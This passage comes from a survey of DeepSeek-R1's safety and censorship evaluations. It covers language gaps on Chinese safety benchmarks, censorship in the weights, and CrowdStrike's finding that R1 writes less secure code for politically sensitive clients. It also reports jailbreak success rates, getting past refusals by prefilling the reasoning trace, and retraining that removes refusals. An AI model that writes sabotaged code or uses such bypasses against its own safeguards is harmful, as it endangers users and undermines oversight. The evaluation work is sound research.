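On CNSafe, R1 gave unsafe responses to about 22% of the Chinese requests and 62% of the English ones. Other tests of R1 found a much smaller language gap or none, and DeepSeek's own results rule out an English rate as high as 62% on the questions it used.

The direction of the gap is unusual too. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found that four earlier models, including ChatGPT and LLaMA-2, were all much less safe outside English. *S-Eval* (2024) found that Baidu's ErnieBot-4.0 was also safer in English, with a safety score of 87.6% against 79.7% in Chinese, although a Chinese developer might be expected to put more safety work into Chinese.

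### CNSafe by language

Ying and colleagues report that attack success rates (ASR) for DeepSeek's models were 21.7 points higher in English on average. That figure combines two models with very different results:

| Category | R1, Chinese | R1, English | V3, Chinese | V3, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of core socialist values | 14.8% | 59.5% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| Discrimination | 27.3% | 54.3% | 14.1% | 21.1% |
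| Commercial misconduct | 28.0% | 69.0% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| Infringement of rights | 19.7% | 66.1% | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| Average | 22.5% | 62.2% | 9.3% | 12.9% |

R1's gap is about 40 points and V3's is under 4. The average of the two is 21.7, which describes neither model.

Ying and colleagues also write that both models did worse in English in every category, but V3 did slightly better in English on commercial misconduct. The published percentages fit 100 requests per subcategory, or 500 on commercial misconduct in each language, so V3 gave 62 unsafe responses in Chinese and 56 in English. Chance could easily explain that difference. Over all four categories, V3 gave about 268 unsafe responses in Chinese and 391 in English, out of 2,900 requests in each language, so its overall gap is probably not due to chance.

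R1's ASR was 13 points higher than V3's in Chinese but 49 points higher in English. When Ying and colleagues ranked R1 against other Chinese companies' models, they used only its Chinese average, which made R1 look slightly safer than Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B (26.6%). The ranking might be quite different in English.

Jailbreaks nearly closed the gap, because they usually worked on R1 in both languages.

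### DeepSeek's test in 50 languages

For the safety report in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek translated its in-house questions into 50 languages, using a language model with human help. It translated the full set into widely used languages and a sample into the others, producing 9,330 questions, an average of about 187 per language.

A safe answer earned 5 points, a refusal 4 and an unsafe answer 0. DeepSeek then divided each model's total by the maximum possible. This is equivalent to:

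Safety score = 100 − unsafe rate − (rejection rate ÷ 5)

The formula makes models look more alike than they are. A model that refuses every question scores 80, and so does a model that answers everything and gives unsafe answers 20% of the time. On the original Chinese and English questions, R1's unsafe rate was 3.2 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, but its score would be only 0.9 points lower, because GPT-4o refuses more often and loses points for it.

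DeepSeek did not publish scores for the original questions, but they can be calculated from the unsafe and rejection rates with the formula. The table compares these calculated scores with the published scores for 50 languages. R1 and V3 ran without the risk control system.

| Model | Chinese and English | 50 languages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.7 | 74.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.8 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 75.2 |
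| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.6 | 88.3 |

Of the four, only V3's score changed by more than a point. V3 led R1 by 7.1 points in Chinese and English but by only 1.1 across the 50 languages. With risk control on, R1 scored 85.9 and V3 86.5 across the 50 languages, close to Claude.

DeepSeek called a language "high-risk" for a model if the model scored below 60 in it. R1 and Claude had no such languages, V3 had one and GPT-4o had two. DeepSeek concludes that R1 has no obvious weakness in any language, but the threshold is lenient, since a score of 60 corresponds to an unsafe rate of 25% to 40%, depending on how often the model refuses. With 187 questions, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so a difference of one or two high-risk languages between models is not meaningful.

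Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with CNSafe. A model that gave unsafe answers to 62% of English questions would score at most 38. The original test is more decisive because half of its 1,120 questions were in English. Even if all of R1's roughly 282 unsafe answers had been in English and none in Chinese, its unsafe rate in English would have been only about 50%.

DeepSeek's questions may have been easier than CNSafe's, or its judge may have been more lenient. A stricter judge might mark as unsafe some answers that DeepSeek's judge accepted because they came with a warning.

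### The same standard in another Chinese test

CHiSafetyBench, which is based on the same Chinese standard as CNSafe, shows how much the choice of questions and judge can matter within one language. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) used it to test R1 and V3 in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. The same China Unicom team later evaluated the distilled models.

| Measure | R1 | V3 |
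|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to risky questions | 0% | 0.43% |
| Risky questions refused | 67.6% | 59.8% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 71.4% | 84.2% |

R1 gave no harmful responses to 463 risky questions, and V3 gave two. The 95% interval for R1's rate of harmful responses is 0% to 0.8%, far below its 22% on CNSafe in Chinese. Both figures come from Chinese prompts, so language can't explain the difference.

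Part of the explanation may be how answers that neither refuse nor do obvious harm were treated. R1 gave 150 such answers, 134 of them to questions on discrimination. It refused 32% of the discrimination questions, while Alibaba's older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat refused 60%. The two results for discrimination could be compatible if CNSafe's judges would have marked some of those 134 answers unsafe.

Stricter judging alone cannot explain the results on social and political values. R1 refused 94% of CHiSafetyBench's questions in that area, so at most 6% of its responses could have been harmful if refusals count as safe. Its rate of harmful responses on CNSafe was 14.8%. Probably CNSafe's questions were harder to recognise as risky, or R1 was more likely to answer them.

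V3 did better than R1 on the multiple-choice questions, mainly because its accuracy on values was 92.0% and R1's was 64.9%. These scores may understate R1's caution. In one published example, about a disputed reef in the South China Sea, R1 stated the Chinese government's position instead of choosing an option. Zhang and colleagues describe the response as safe but list it among the models' bad cases.

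### Tests of related and newer models

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) tested R1 in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. It scored a refusal as 1, a partial or evasive answer as 0.5 and full compliance as 0. R1 averaged 0.45 in English and 0.48 across all four languages, which implies about 0.49 in the other three. The lower English score matches the direction of the CNSafe results, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance, and the test did not include Chinese.

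DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the same small advantage outside English, scoring 0.49 in English and 0.52 overall. Two other Chinese open models did better in English. Qwen3-235B scored 0.67 in English and 0.60 overall, and Kimi K2 scored 0.62 and 0.58. Chinese models are therefore not consistently less safe in English than in other languages.

The closest comparison of Chinese and English prompts covers smaller models related to R1. *Strata-Sword* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2025) translated 100 harmful English requests into Chinese, then built jailbreaks from them. The table gives the ASR for plain requests and for simple jailbreaks, which used the same six methods in both languages.

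| Model | Plain, English | Plain, Chinese | Jailbreaks, English | Jailbreaks, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 7B | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.0% | 47.5% |
| R1 student, 14B | 10.0% | 8.0% | 22.0% | 32.0% |
| R1-0528 student, 8B | 1.0% | 0% | 9.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | 0% | 13.1% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.0% | 1.0% | 21.0% | 14.0% |

For plain requests, results were almost the same in Chinese and English. Under simple jailbreaks, all three distilled DeepSeek models did worse in Chinese, although only the 8B model's gap is clearly larger than chance. At the hardest level, some of the attacks differed between the languages, so the effect of language can't be separated from the effect of the attack.

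Zhao and colleagues argue that DeepSeek's fine-tuning made the 8B model safer than Qwen3-8B in English but less safe in Chinese. However, their text mistakenly uses Qwen3-14B's figures as the baseline. In their table, Qwen3-8B's average ASR was 31.6% in English and 26.1% in Chinese, while the DeepSeek model's was 16.0% and 24.0%. The fine-tuned model was therefore much safer in English and about as safe in Chinese.

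Newer open models show no common pattern. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) expanded HarmBench's 200 standard requests into 60 languages. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B complied with 0.5% of the original English requests and an average of 0.4% of the translated ones. The rates for gpt-oss-20b were 0% and 0.4%, so neither model showed much of a gap. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct complied more often with the translated requests (13.7%, against 0% in English), while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct complied less often (5.3%, against 13.0%). The translated requests also replaced some harmful terms with others of the same kind, so these differences do not come from language alone.

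A model that rarely gives harmful answers to plain requests may still give them more often when it uses tools. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that retrieve web pages for a user. Among models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, the rate of harmful answers was 12.5 points higher when the models answered in Chinese or Hindi than when they answered in English. Most of the increase came from Qwen3.5-27B in Chinese, whereas R1 was less safe in English than in Chinese on CNSafe.

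### Possible causes of the CNSafe gap

The LLM judges might have missed harmful content in Chinese, a known problem with some judges. *Minionese* (2026) translates responses back into English before scoring them because its judge, WildGuard, is less reliable in other languages. But the two judges that Ying and colleagues used, from OpenAI and Alibaba, should handle Chinese well.

V3's results also count against judge bias, which could explain some of R1's gap between the two languages but probably not most of it. If R1 was equally unsafe in both, the judges would have had to miss about 64% of its unsafe Chinese answers to lower its rate from 62% in English to 22% in Chinese. Missing the same share of V3's would have lowered its rate from 12.9% in English to 4.7% in Chinese, but its Chinese rate was 9.3%.

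Translation has a similar problem as an explanation, because both models received the same prompts. It can still distort results. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave less harmful answers to translated jailbreaks even when they didn't refuse, apparently because they followed long role-play instructions less well outside English. Its 768-token limit also cut off more answers in other languages, which lowered their harm scores. A length limit could affect R1 more than V3, since R1 writes a reasoning trace first. But DeepSeek trained both models mainly on Chinese and English, so poor comprehension and longer text are unlikely to explain a 40-point gap between those two languages.

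Another possible explanation is that CNSafe is based on a Chinese standard. A question that is plainly sensitive under Chinese rules might look ordinary in English, so R1 might answer it. This fits the category on socialist values, where R1's ASR was four times as high in English, but it fits the other categories less well. The widest gap, 46 points, was for infringement of rights, which includes invasion of privacy and damage to people's reputations. People outside China also recognise these as harms.

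R1's safety training may have used mostly Chinese prompts. Ying and colleagues suggest more generally that DeepSeek's safety training may not carry over well between languages. DeepSeek wrote its in-house test questions in Chinese before translating them, so it may have prepared its training prompts the same way. Training on mostly Chinese prompts could also explain the difference between R1 and V3, because the two models had separate safety training.

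Some related evidence suggests that DeepSeek's caution in Chinese depends on the subject. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) asked models to rate how acceptable behaviours were. In Mandarin, DeepSeek was stricter than four Western models about dilemmas involving institutions (2.36 against 2.84, where lower is stricter) but more permissive about personal ones (2.12 against 1.79). Its extra strictness about institutions was much smaller in English. The study attributes the pattern to content moderation in the Mandarin training data. However, giving moral ratings is a different task from refusing harmful requests.

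The 50-language test is the best evidence against a large Chinese advantage. R1's score rose by half a point when DeepSeek moved from a test that was half Chinese to one spread over 50 languages. It should have dropped if R1's safety training had worked mainly in Chinese. The distilled models' nearly equal results on plain requests also suggest there is no large advantage, but they are weaker evidence because DeepSeek never trained those models with R1's safety reward.

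R1's reasoning trace could also contribute. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its trace in one language, so a Chinese request will usually lead to a Chinese trace. Chinese and English traces may treat the same request differently. Researchers could test this by giving R1 the CNSafe requests in one language, starting its trace in the other, and judging only the final answers. If the unsafe rate followed the language of the trace, the cause would be R1's reasoning, not the wording of the requests.

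## Political censorship and state narratives

On the Chinese safety benchmarks, declining to answer a political question can count as safe. Researchers outside China usually call this censorship and have found a great deal of it in R1. In one test of 96 sensitive topics, R1 censored more than 90% of its responses on 86 of them. The censorship persists when people download the weights and run R1 privately.

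### Filters and weights

DeepSeek's hosted service censors R1 from outside the model. *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by Human Rights in China, describes tests in which DeepSeek's chatbot avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and deleted its own answers. DeepSeek's risk control system, which can withdraw an answer, would explain the deletions.

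DeepSeek's API also has a filter. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used the API to send 646 politically sensitive topics to R1. The API returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" for four of them and a blank reply for eight.

Removing the filters does not remove the censorship, because some of it is in the weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, believe R1 was the first model to censor in this way when run locally. It takes three main forms:

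- R1 skips its reasoning trace and gives a stock official statement. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China.
- R1 skips the trace and says that it cannot answer.
- R1 writes a full trace, sometimes with a detailed plan for helping the user, and then refuses. The security firm CrowdStrike, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), calls this an "intrinsic kill switch".

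Chinese law gives companies a reason to want this behaviour. CrowdStrike points to China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which require providers to "adhere to core socialist values". The measures prohibit content that could incite subversion, endanger national security or undermine national unity, and providers must explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. A service must also register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before its public launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS. These rules are aimed at services, so a company could in principle comply by using filters alone. But a model that already follows the rules needs less filtering, which may be why downloaded copies of R1 are censored too.

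### How often R1 censors

Naseh and colleagues wanted questions that R1 censors but other models answer. They began with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, archived by China Digital Times, an independent news organisation. They drew up 96 topics from these articles, collected questions on those topics from Reddit and Twitter, and had GPT-4o write more. They discarded any question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, gave the rest to R1, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 responded to 97.3% of these with stock statements and refused the other 2.7%.

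R1's censorship rate on this set is 100% because Naseh and colleagues included only questions it had censored. To estimate how often R1 censors, they ran a separate test with 30 new questions on each topic, written by GPT-4.1. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the 96 topics. The lowest rates were 67% for the Great Leap Forward, 73% for a topic combining smog with the Lei Yang case, and 77% for the Dalai Lama.

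Discarding unsafe questions makes a large difference when measuring political censorship. In January 2025, Promptfoo put 1,156 questions to DeepSeek's model (The Washington Times, 2025). Naseh and colleagues examined a public set of 1,156 prompts about China, apparently the same one, and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of them. Many were requests for something harmful in a Chinese setting, so refusing them was weak evidence of political censorship.

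The researchers also translated their 10,030 questions and tried them on other DeepSeek models:

| Model | Language | Censored |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1 | Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1 | Korean | 81.3% |
| R1 | Farsi | 61.2% |
| V3 | English | 13.4% |
| Six distilled models | English | 0.15% to 0.30% |

The table can't show whether R1 censors more in English or in Chinese, because the set excludes questions that R1 answered in English. The three translations are easier to compare with one another. Naseh and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's censorship training put less emphasis on Korean and Farsi.

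Selection also exaggerates the gap between R1 and V3, because the set leaves out anything that V3 censors and R1 does not. But a difference of 87 points is probably too large for selection alone to explain. The two models share a pretrained base, so the text DeepSeek gathered for pretraining can't explain the difference. R1 must have acquired much of its censorship in later training.

### The distilled models

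R1 may have acquired its censorship during its final round of reinforcement learning. Most of the distilled models' training examples predate that round, and the models' low censorship rates suggest that those examples contained almost no censorship. DeepSeek's remark that safety training made R1 refuse some questions on Chinese SimpleQA fits this explanation. However, DeepSeek could also have removed censored responses from the examples before training the distilled models on them.

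Distillation can pass censorship on. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored responses about Taiwan. With ten of these responses, the fine-tuned model censored 82% of held-out questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, but the censorship spread to other Chinese topics.

Later papers have misreported the result for DeepSeek's own distilled models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Naseh and colleagues for the claim that R1's censorship transfers to its distilled models, and Qiu and colleagues write that the distilled Qwen models censored much more than R1 did in their own test. Naseh and colleagues published a censorship rate of at most 0.30% for those models.

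There is better evidence of censorship in the Llama 70B student. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a crawler to find out what a model refuses to discuss without deciding on the topics beforehand. It starts from the phrase "a sensitive topic" and works in a loop:

1. The researchers write the opening of the model's reply so that it continues with a list of forbidden topics.
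2. Software removes duplicates.
3. The model writes six requests about each new topic and then tries to answer them. If it refuses to write or answer at least half, the topic counts as refused.
4. Refused topics become starting points for the next search.

To check the method, Rager and colleagues ran it on Tulu-3-8B, a model whose safety training data is public. The crawler found 83% of the 36 kinds of request that Tulu had learned to refuse, compared with 77% when they just asked the model for a list.

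Asking the distilled Llama 70B model directly revealed no refusals specific to China, but the crawler found them in all 11 political categories that Rager and colleagues list, including human rights, COVID-19 and China's political system. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, from which the distilled model was fine-tuned, refused none of the 11. The crawler's findings are hard to reconcile with the 0.15% refusal rate that Naseh and colleagues measured for the same distilled model on 10,030 questions about similar subjects.

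The findings may disagree partly because the crawler looks for refusals and counts a topic even when the model only declines to write requests about it. The two teams may also have started the model's replies differently. Software that runs a reasoning model can begin the reasoning trace for it, which makes the trace harder for the model to skip. Neither team tested whether this explains the disagreement.

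### Why a skipped trace matters

Rager and colleagues call the skipped reasoning trace "thought suppression". In a balanced set of 300 responses from the distilled Llama 70B model, 96% of refusals had an empty trace, but only 60% of the responses with an empty trace were refusals. The others included short harmless answers and long answers that followed the Communist Party's position.

Skipping the reasoning trace by itself causes few refusals. When Rager and colleagues forced an empty trace on 100 harmless questions, the student model refused three, including one about types of tea.

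Making the model reason has a much larger effect. Naseh and colleagues found that when they started R1's reasoning trace for it, R1 continued reasoning and fully answered 97.9% of the 10,030 questions it had censored, though a full answer isn't necessarily accurate. In most of the remaining cases, it reasoned at length but still refused or gave a stock statement. R1 therefore still has information about these subjects, and its training has mostly taught it not to start reasoning about them.

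*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a "Chinese government alignment" feature, a recurring pattern of internal activity, in both a DeepSeek-R1 model and Qwen3. The study used 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tibet and press freedom to measure how the feature affects answers.

### What R1 thinks and what it answers

Qiu and colleagues compared R1's reasoning traces with its answers. They took their 646 topics from China Digital Times as well, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each, and added 20 topics unrelated to China as a baseline.

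Apart from the 12 blocked or blank replies, every trace mentioned at least one keyword from the prompt, but in 72 cases (11%) the answer contained none of the prompt's keywords. These cases were concentrated in law enforcement, politics and history, and mostly involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action. None of the 20 baseline topics produced such an answer.

R1 therefore seems to have reasoned about nearly all of these topics, whereas Naseh and colleagues found that it usually skipped its reasoning trace. One reason could be the wording, since Qiu and colleagues asked for comments on a "social issue". Many of their topics, such as public health and the economy, are also milder than Tiananmen, and they used DeepSeek's API, which may start the trace differently.

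The other half of the study is less convincing. To see what R1 had left out, Qiu and colleagues gave each trace to V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have written. R1's real answers used words such as "transparency", "objective" and "government" less often than V3's replies did. R1 writes both the trace and the answer, but the researchers justify the method by saying that R1 passes its trace to a base model, which writes the answer. V3 is also a separately trained model, so some of the missing words may only reflect its style.

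They also found that R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more than V3 did. They linked this to propaganda because both words are common in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, but such common words are weak evidence of propaganda.

### CAISI's narrative scores

CAISI measures something different from refusal, namely how far a model repeats the party's claims. For its September 2025 evaluation it asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, as Daily Security Review reported. It then checked each answer for talking points of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). CAISI defines the resulting "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of talking points that a model agrees with when asked a question. In other words:

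Score = average over all questions of (talking points the model agrees with ÷ talking points checked) × 100%

A score of 25% could mean that a model repeats a quarter of the talking points on every question, or all of them on a quarter of the questions.

NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading narratives four times as often as the US models. Ticong gives some of the underlying rates, which were 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for V3.1 and 2% to 3% for the US models. Despite this gap, V3.1 did not repeat most of the Chinese Communist Party's claims by this measure, even in Chinese. NIST's CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so the hosted service's filters can't have caused the difference.

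In December 2025 CAISI published scores for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An English-only test would have made it look almost uncensored. Its Chinese score was about the same as R1-0528's, which CAISI calls the most censored Chinese model it had tested. China Media Project reached a similar view of R1-0528 using data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai, in which the model gave more template answers than any earlier DeepSeek release.

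CAISI warns that V3.1's 12% and Kimi's 26% are not directly comparable, because it added questions and talking points between the two reports. The scores therefore don't show that Kimi is twice as aligned with the party. A model that repeats one of the four talking points checked on a question scores 25%. If CAISI adds four more and the model repeats none of them, the same answer scores 12.5%. Adding talking points that the model does repeat would raise the score. Comparisons within one report, such as Kimi with R1-0528, avoid this problem.

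Taken literally, the score also does not detect censorship through refusals, because a model that refused every question would agree with no talking points and score zero.

### Political words and insecure code

On 20 November 2025, CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects sensitive in China. The firm ran the full R1 model from its weights for the tests, so no outside filter was involved.

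CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. It then added irrelevant details to the system prompt about who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. It tested 121 versions of the system prompt, including one without these details, and gave R1 each task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 prompts. An LLM judge scored the code from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 responses that a person also scored, the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

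When the prompt had no added details, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable. The rate was 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as almost 50%.

Each version produced 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs and 19% is about 48. In a single comparison, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. With 120 versions compared against the baseline, chance could produce three or four such gaps. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, but doesn't say whether it adjusted for the number of comparisons. The effect may be real, but it is probably smaller in most cases than the Tibet example suggests.

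The refusals are stronger evidence. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Some of R1's reasoning traces contained a remark that the group was sensitive, a decision to focus on the technical request and a plan for the code, but R1 then refused.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The application worked but let anyone open the administration page, and 35% of the versions stored passwords insecurely. A request for a football fan club's website produced less severe flaws.

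CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. It suggests the cause could be emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has unintended effects on unrelated behaviour. Training R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this association may have affected its code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm this.

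In the same paper, the Llama 70B student often showed even stronger effects than R1, which complicates the explanation because DeepSeek never put the student through R1's reinforcement learning. The student's association would have to come from its training examples or from Llama itself. Running the same tasks on a decensored version of R1, such as Perplexity's R1 1776, would help show whether political training is responsible.

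A second company, Hirundo, has since reported a similar effect in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), by the anoni.net community, Hirundo found that the security of the model's code changes with the client named in the system prompt. Hirundo also publishes a modified version of the model, so it has an interest in the result, and anoni.net had found no independent replication by 1 November 2026.

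### Newer Chinese models

CAISI's 2026 reports don't show whether the censorship has eased. CAISI (2026) gives no narrative score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives none for that model. Its joint report with the UK's AI Security Institute on Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only cyberattacks.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu report substantially higher refusal rates for models developed in China than for Western models. According to CEIAS's summary of their results, which cover nine models and 145 political questions, refusal rates were 30% to 60% for the Chinese models and 0% to 3% for the Western ones.

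Counting refusals alone misses slanted answers, so a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics from the German company Aleph Alpha covers both. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

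*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models refused requests for help in organising people substantially more often than requests to express a political opinion, even when the activity was lawful, peaceful and supportive of the government. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in R1 and connected it with earlier research on Chinese internet censors, who tended to tolerate criticism but suppress calls for collective action. The models are less tolerant than this comparison suggests, since they also refused 42% of anti-government requests that had little potential to mobilise anyone.

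Some recent Chinese models openly criticise the Chinese government. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. When asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and described the violations as extensively documented. Ozerov concludes that Chinese models are less uniformly pro-party than is commonly thought.

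### National bias in US models

Most of these tests could not have detected an American bias. CAISI checked answers only for the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Naseh and colleagues counted a refusal as R1's own censorship only if three American models rated the question acceptable, so they would have discarded any subject that an American model wrongly rated unsafe. Ozerov's definition of a "pro-China lean" includes describing the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective".

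Qiu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Buyl and colleagues whose title states the broader view, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, discusses CrowdStrike's results alongside bias in Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. A fair comparison would ask about both countries in both languages, as Lim and Röttger (2026) set out to do in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*. They note that there is little evidence on political bias across languages and across models from different countries.

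US models can also pick up Chinese state narratives without their developers intending it. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* paper in which several Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from China's state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had been trained on the material.

The evidence doesn't support treating Chinese and American models as equivalent in what they refuse to discuss. Rager and colleagues' crawler started from a generic phrase, so it could have uncovered American political taboos. In Llama-3.3-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, it found refusals about crime, weapons, self-harm and similar subjects, but no political category like those it found in the DeepSeek model. The crawler looked only for refusals, so these results don't show whether the models differ in how they slant their answers.

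## Modified versions of DeepSeek-R1: decensored and safety-retrained

Microsoft retrained R1 so that it answered 99.3% of a set of politically blocked questions, up from 30.7%, and gave harmful answers less than half as often. Developers can therefore remove R1's political censorship without weakening its refusals of harmful requests. Other groups have used the public weights to remove only the censorship, to strengthen both kinds of refusal, or to remove a model's refusals entirely. The table lists the main decensored and safety-retrained versions, two of which have the same name.

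| Version | Made by | Starting model | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | Perplexity | R1 | Remove political censorship |
| MAI-DS-R1 | Microsoft | R1 | Remove political censorship and refuse more harmful requests |
| R1 Slim | Multiverse Computing | R1 | Remove political censorship and shrink the model |
| RealSafe-R1 | Tsinghua University and partners | Five distilled models | Refuse more harmful requests |
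| DeepSeek-R1-Safe | China Unicom | R1, with matching versions of all six distilled models | Meet Chinese safety standards |
| DeepSeek-R1-Safe | Zhejiang University and Huawei | R1 | Meet Chinese safety standards |

### R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a decensored version of DeepSeek-R1, in February 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the training. Human experts listed about 300 topics that are censored in China, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text about them in several languages. Perplexity used it to select 40,000 prompts, then fine-tuned R1 on curated answers to them.

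Perplexity then tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using people and LLM judges to look for evasive or sanitised answers. R1 1776 answered all of them without censorship, while the original R1 censored about 85%. The model card, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, also says that the new model reasons as well as R1, but it reports no test on harmful requests.

Microsoft trained its version on more data. *MAI-DS-R1* lists about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases, and 110,000 safety examples from the public training data for the Tulu 3 models. R1 generated the reasoning traces and answers for both sets. Naseh and colleagues showed that R1 still has the information it censors by supplying the start of its reasoning trace. Microsoft does not say how it got R1 to answer.

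Microsoft tested R1 1776 alongside R1 and its own model. Its results largely confirm Perplexity's claim about censorship, even though Microsoft was comparing its product with a rival's. The first two rows of the table come from 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, and the next two from 320 HarmBench requests without jailbreaks.

| Measure | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked questions answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
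| Relevance of answers, from 0 to 4 | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests, ASR for final answers | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful requests, ASR for reasoning traces | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
| Maths word problems in Chinese, correct | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |

R1 1776 gave 154 harmful answers and R1 gave 141, a difference that could be due to chance. Eight of the 13 extra answers were misinformation. Political retraining might well make a model more compliant in that category, but it had only 54 requests. Decensoring R1 this way did not make it safer or much more willing to help with harmful requests.

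The lower rate for R1 1776's traces is probably misleading. Microsoft lists 67 parse errors for them, compared with 26 for R1's, and the published percentages imply that Microsoft counted those cases as safe. With those cases excluded, the rates are 41% for R1 1776 and 43% for R1.

MAI-DS-R1's improvement is clearer. It gave 74 fewer harmful answers than R1, although 39 of those concerned copyright. On the 240 requests not about copyright, its attack success rate (ASR) was 19%, compared with 34% for R1. Harmful answers about chemical and biological threats fell from 15 to 6 out of 42, while those about cybercrime fell less, from 27 to 20 out of 52. Microsoft reports no results for jailbreaks or over-refusal, so part of the gain could come from the model refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones.

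Neither version lost much reasoning ability in English. All three models scored 73.3% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. But R1 1776 gave 21 more wrong answers out of 250 on mathematics problems in Chinese, even though its score on the English versions hardly changed. Perplexity's claim that decensoring had no effect on reasoning is therefore too broad.

### Compression and R1 Slim

Compressing a decensored model can bring back its censorship. Rager and colleagues ran their crawler on the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 and found the model resistant to censorship at full precision. In a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, the crawler again found refusals that matched the Communist Party's positions. One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so rounding them can undo some of the changes.

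Few people can run a model of R1's size at full precision, and Hugging Face listed 12 quantised versions of the full R1 1776 in November 2025. The crawler result may not apply to these versions because it comes from a smaller model, and Perplexity's results may not apply either because they come from the original weights.

Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that sells compression software, made R1 Slim, a compressed and decensored version of R1. The company reports in *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) that it removed more than 300 billion of R1's 671 billion parameters. It used tensor networks, a mathematical tool from quantum physics, to find the parameters that contributed least. It also located and removed weights that it linked to political restrictions, and retrained the model to recover lost accuracy.

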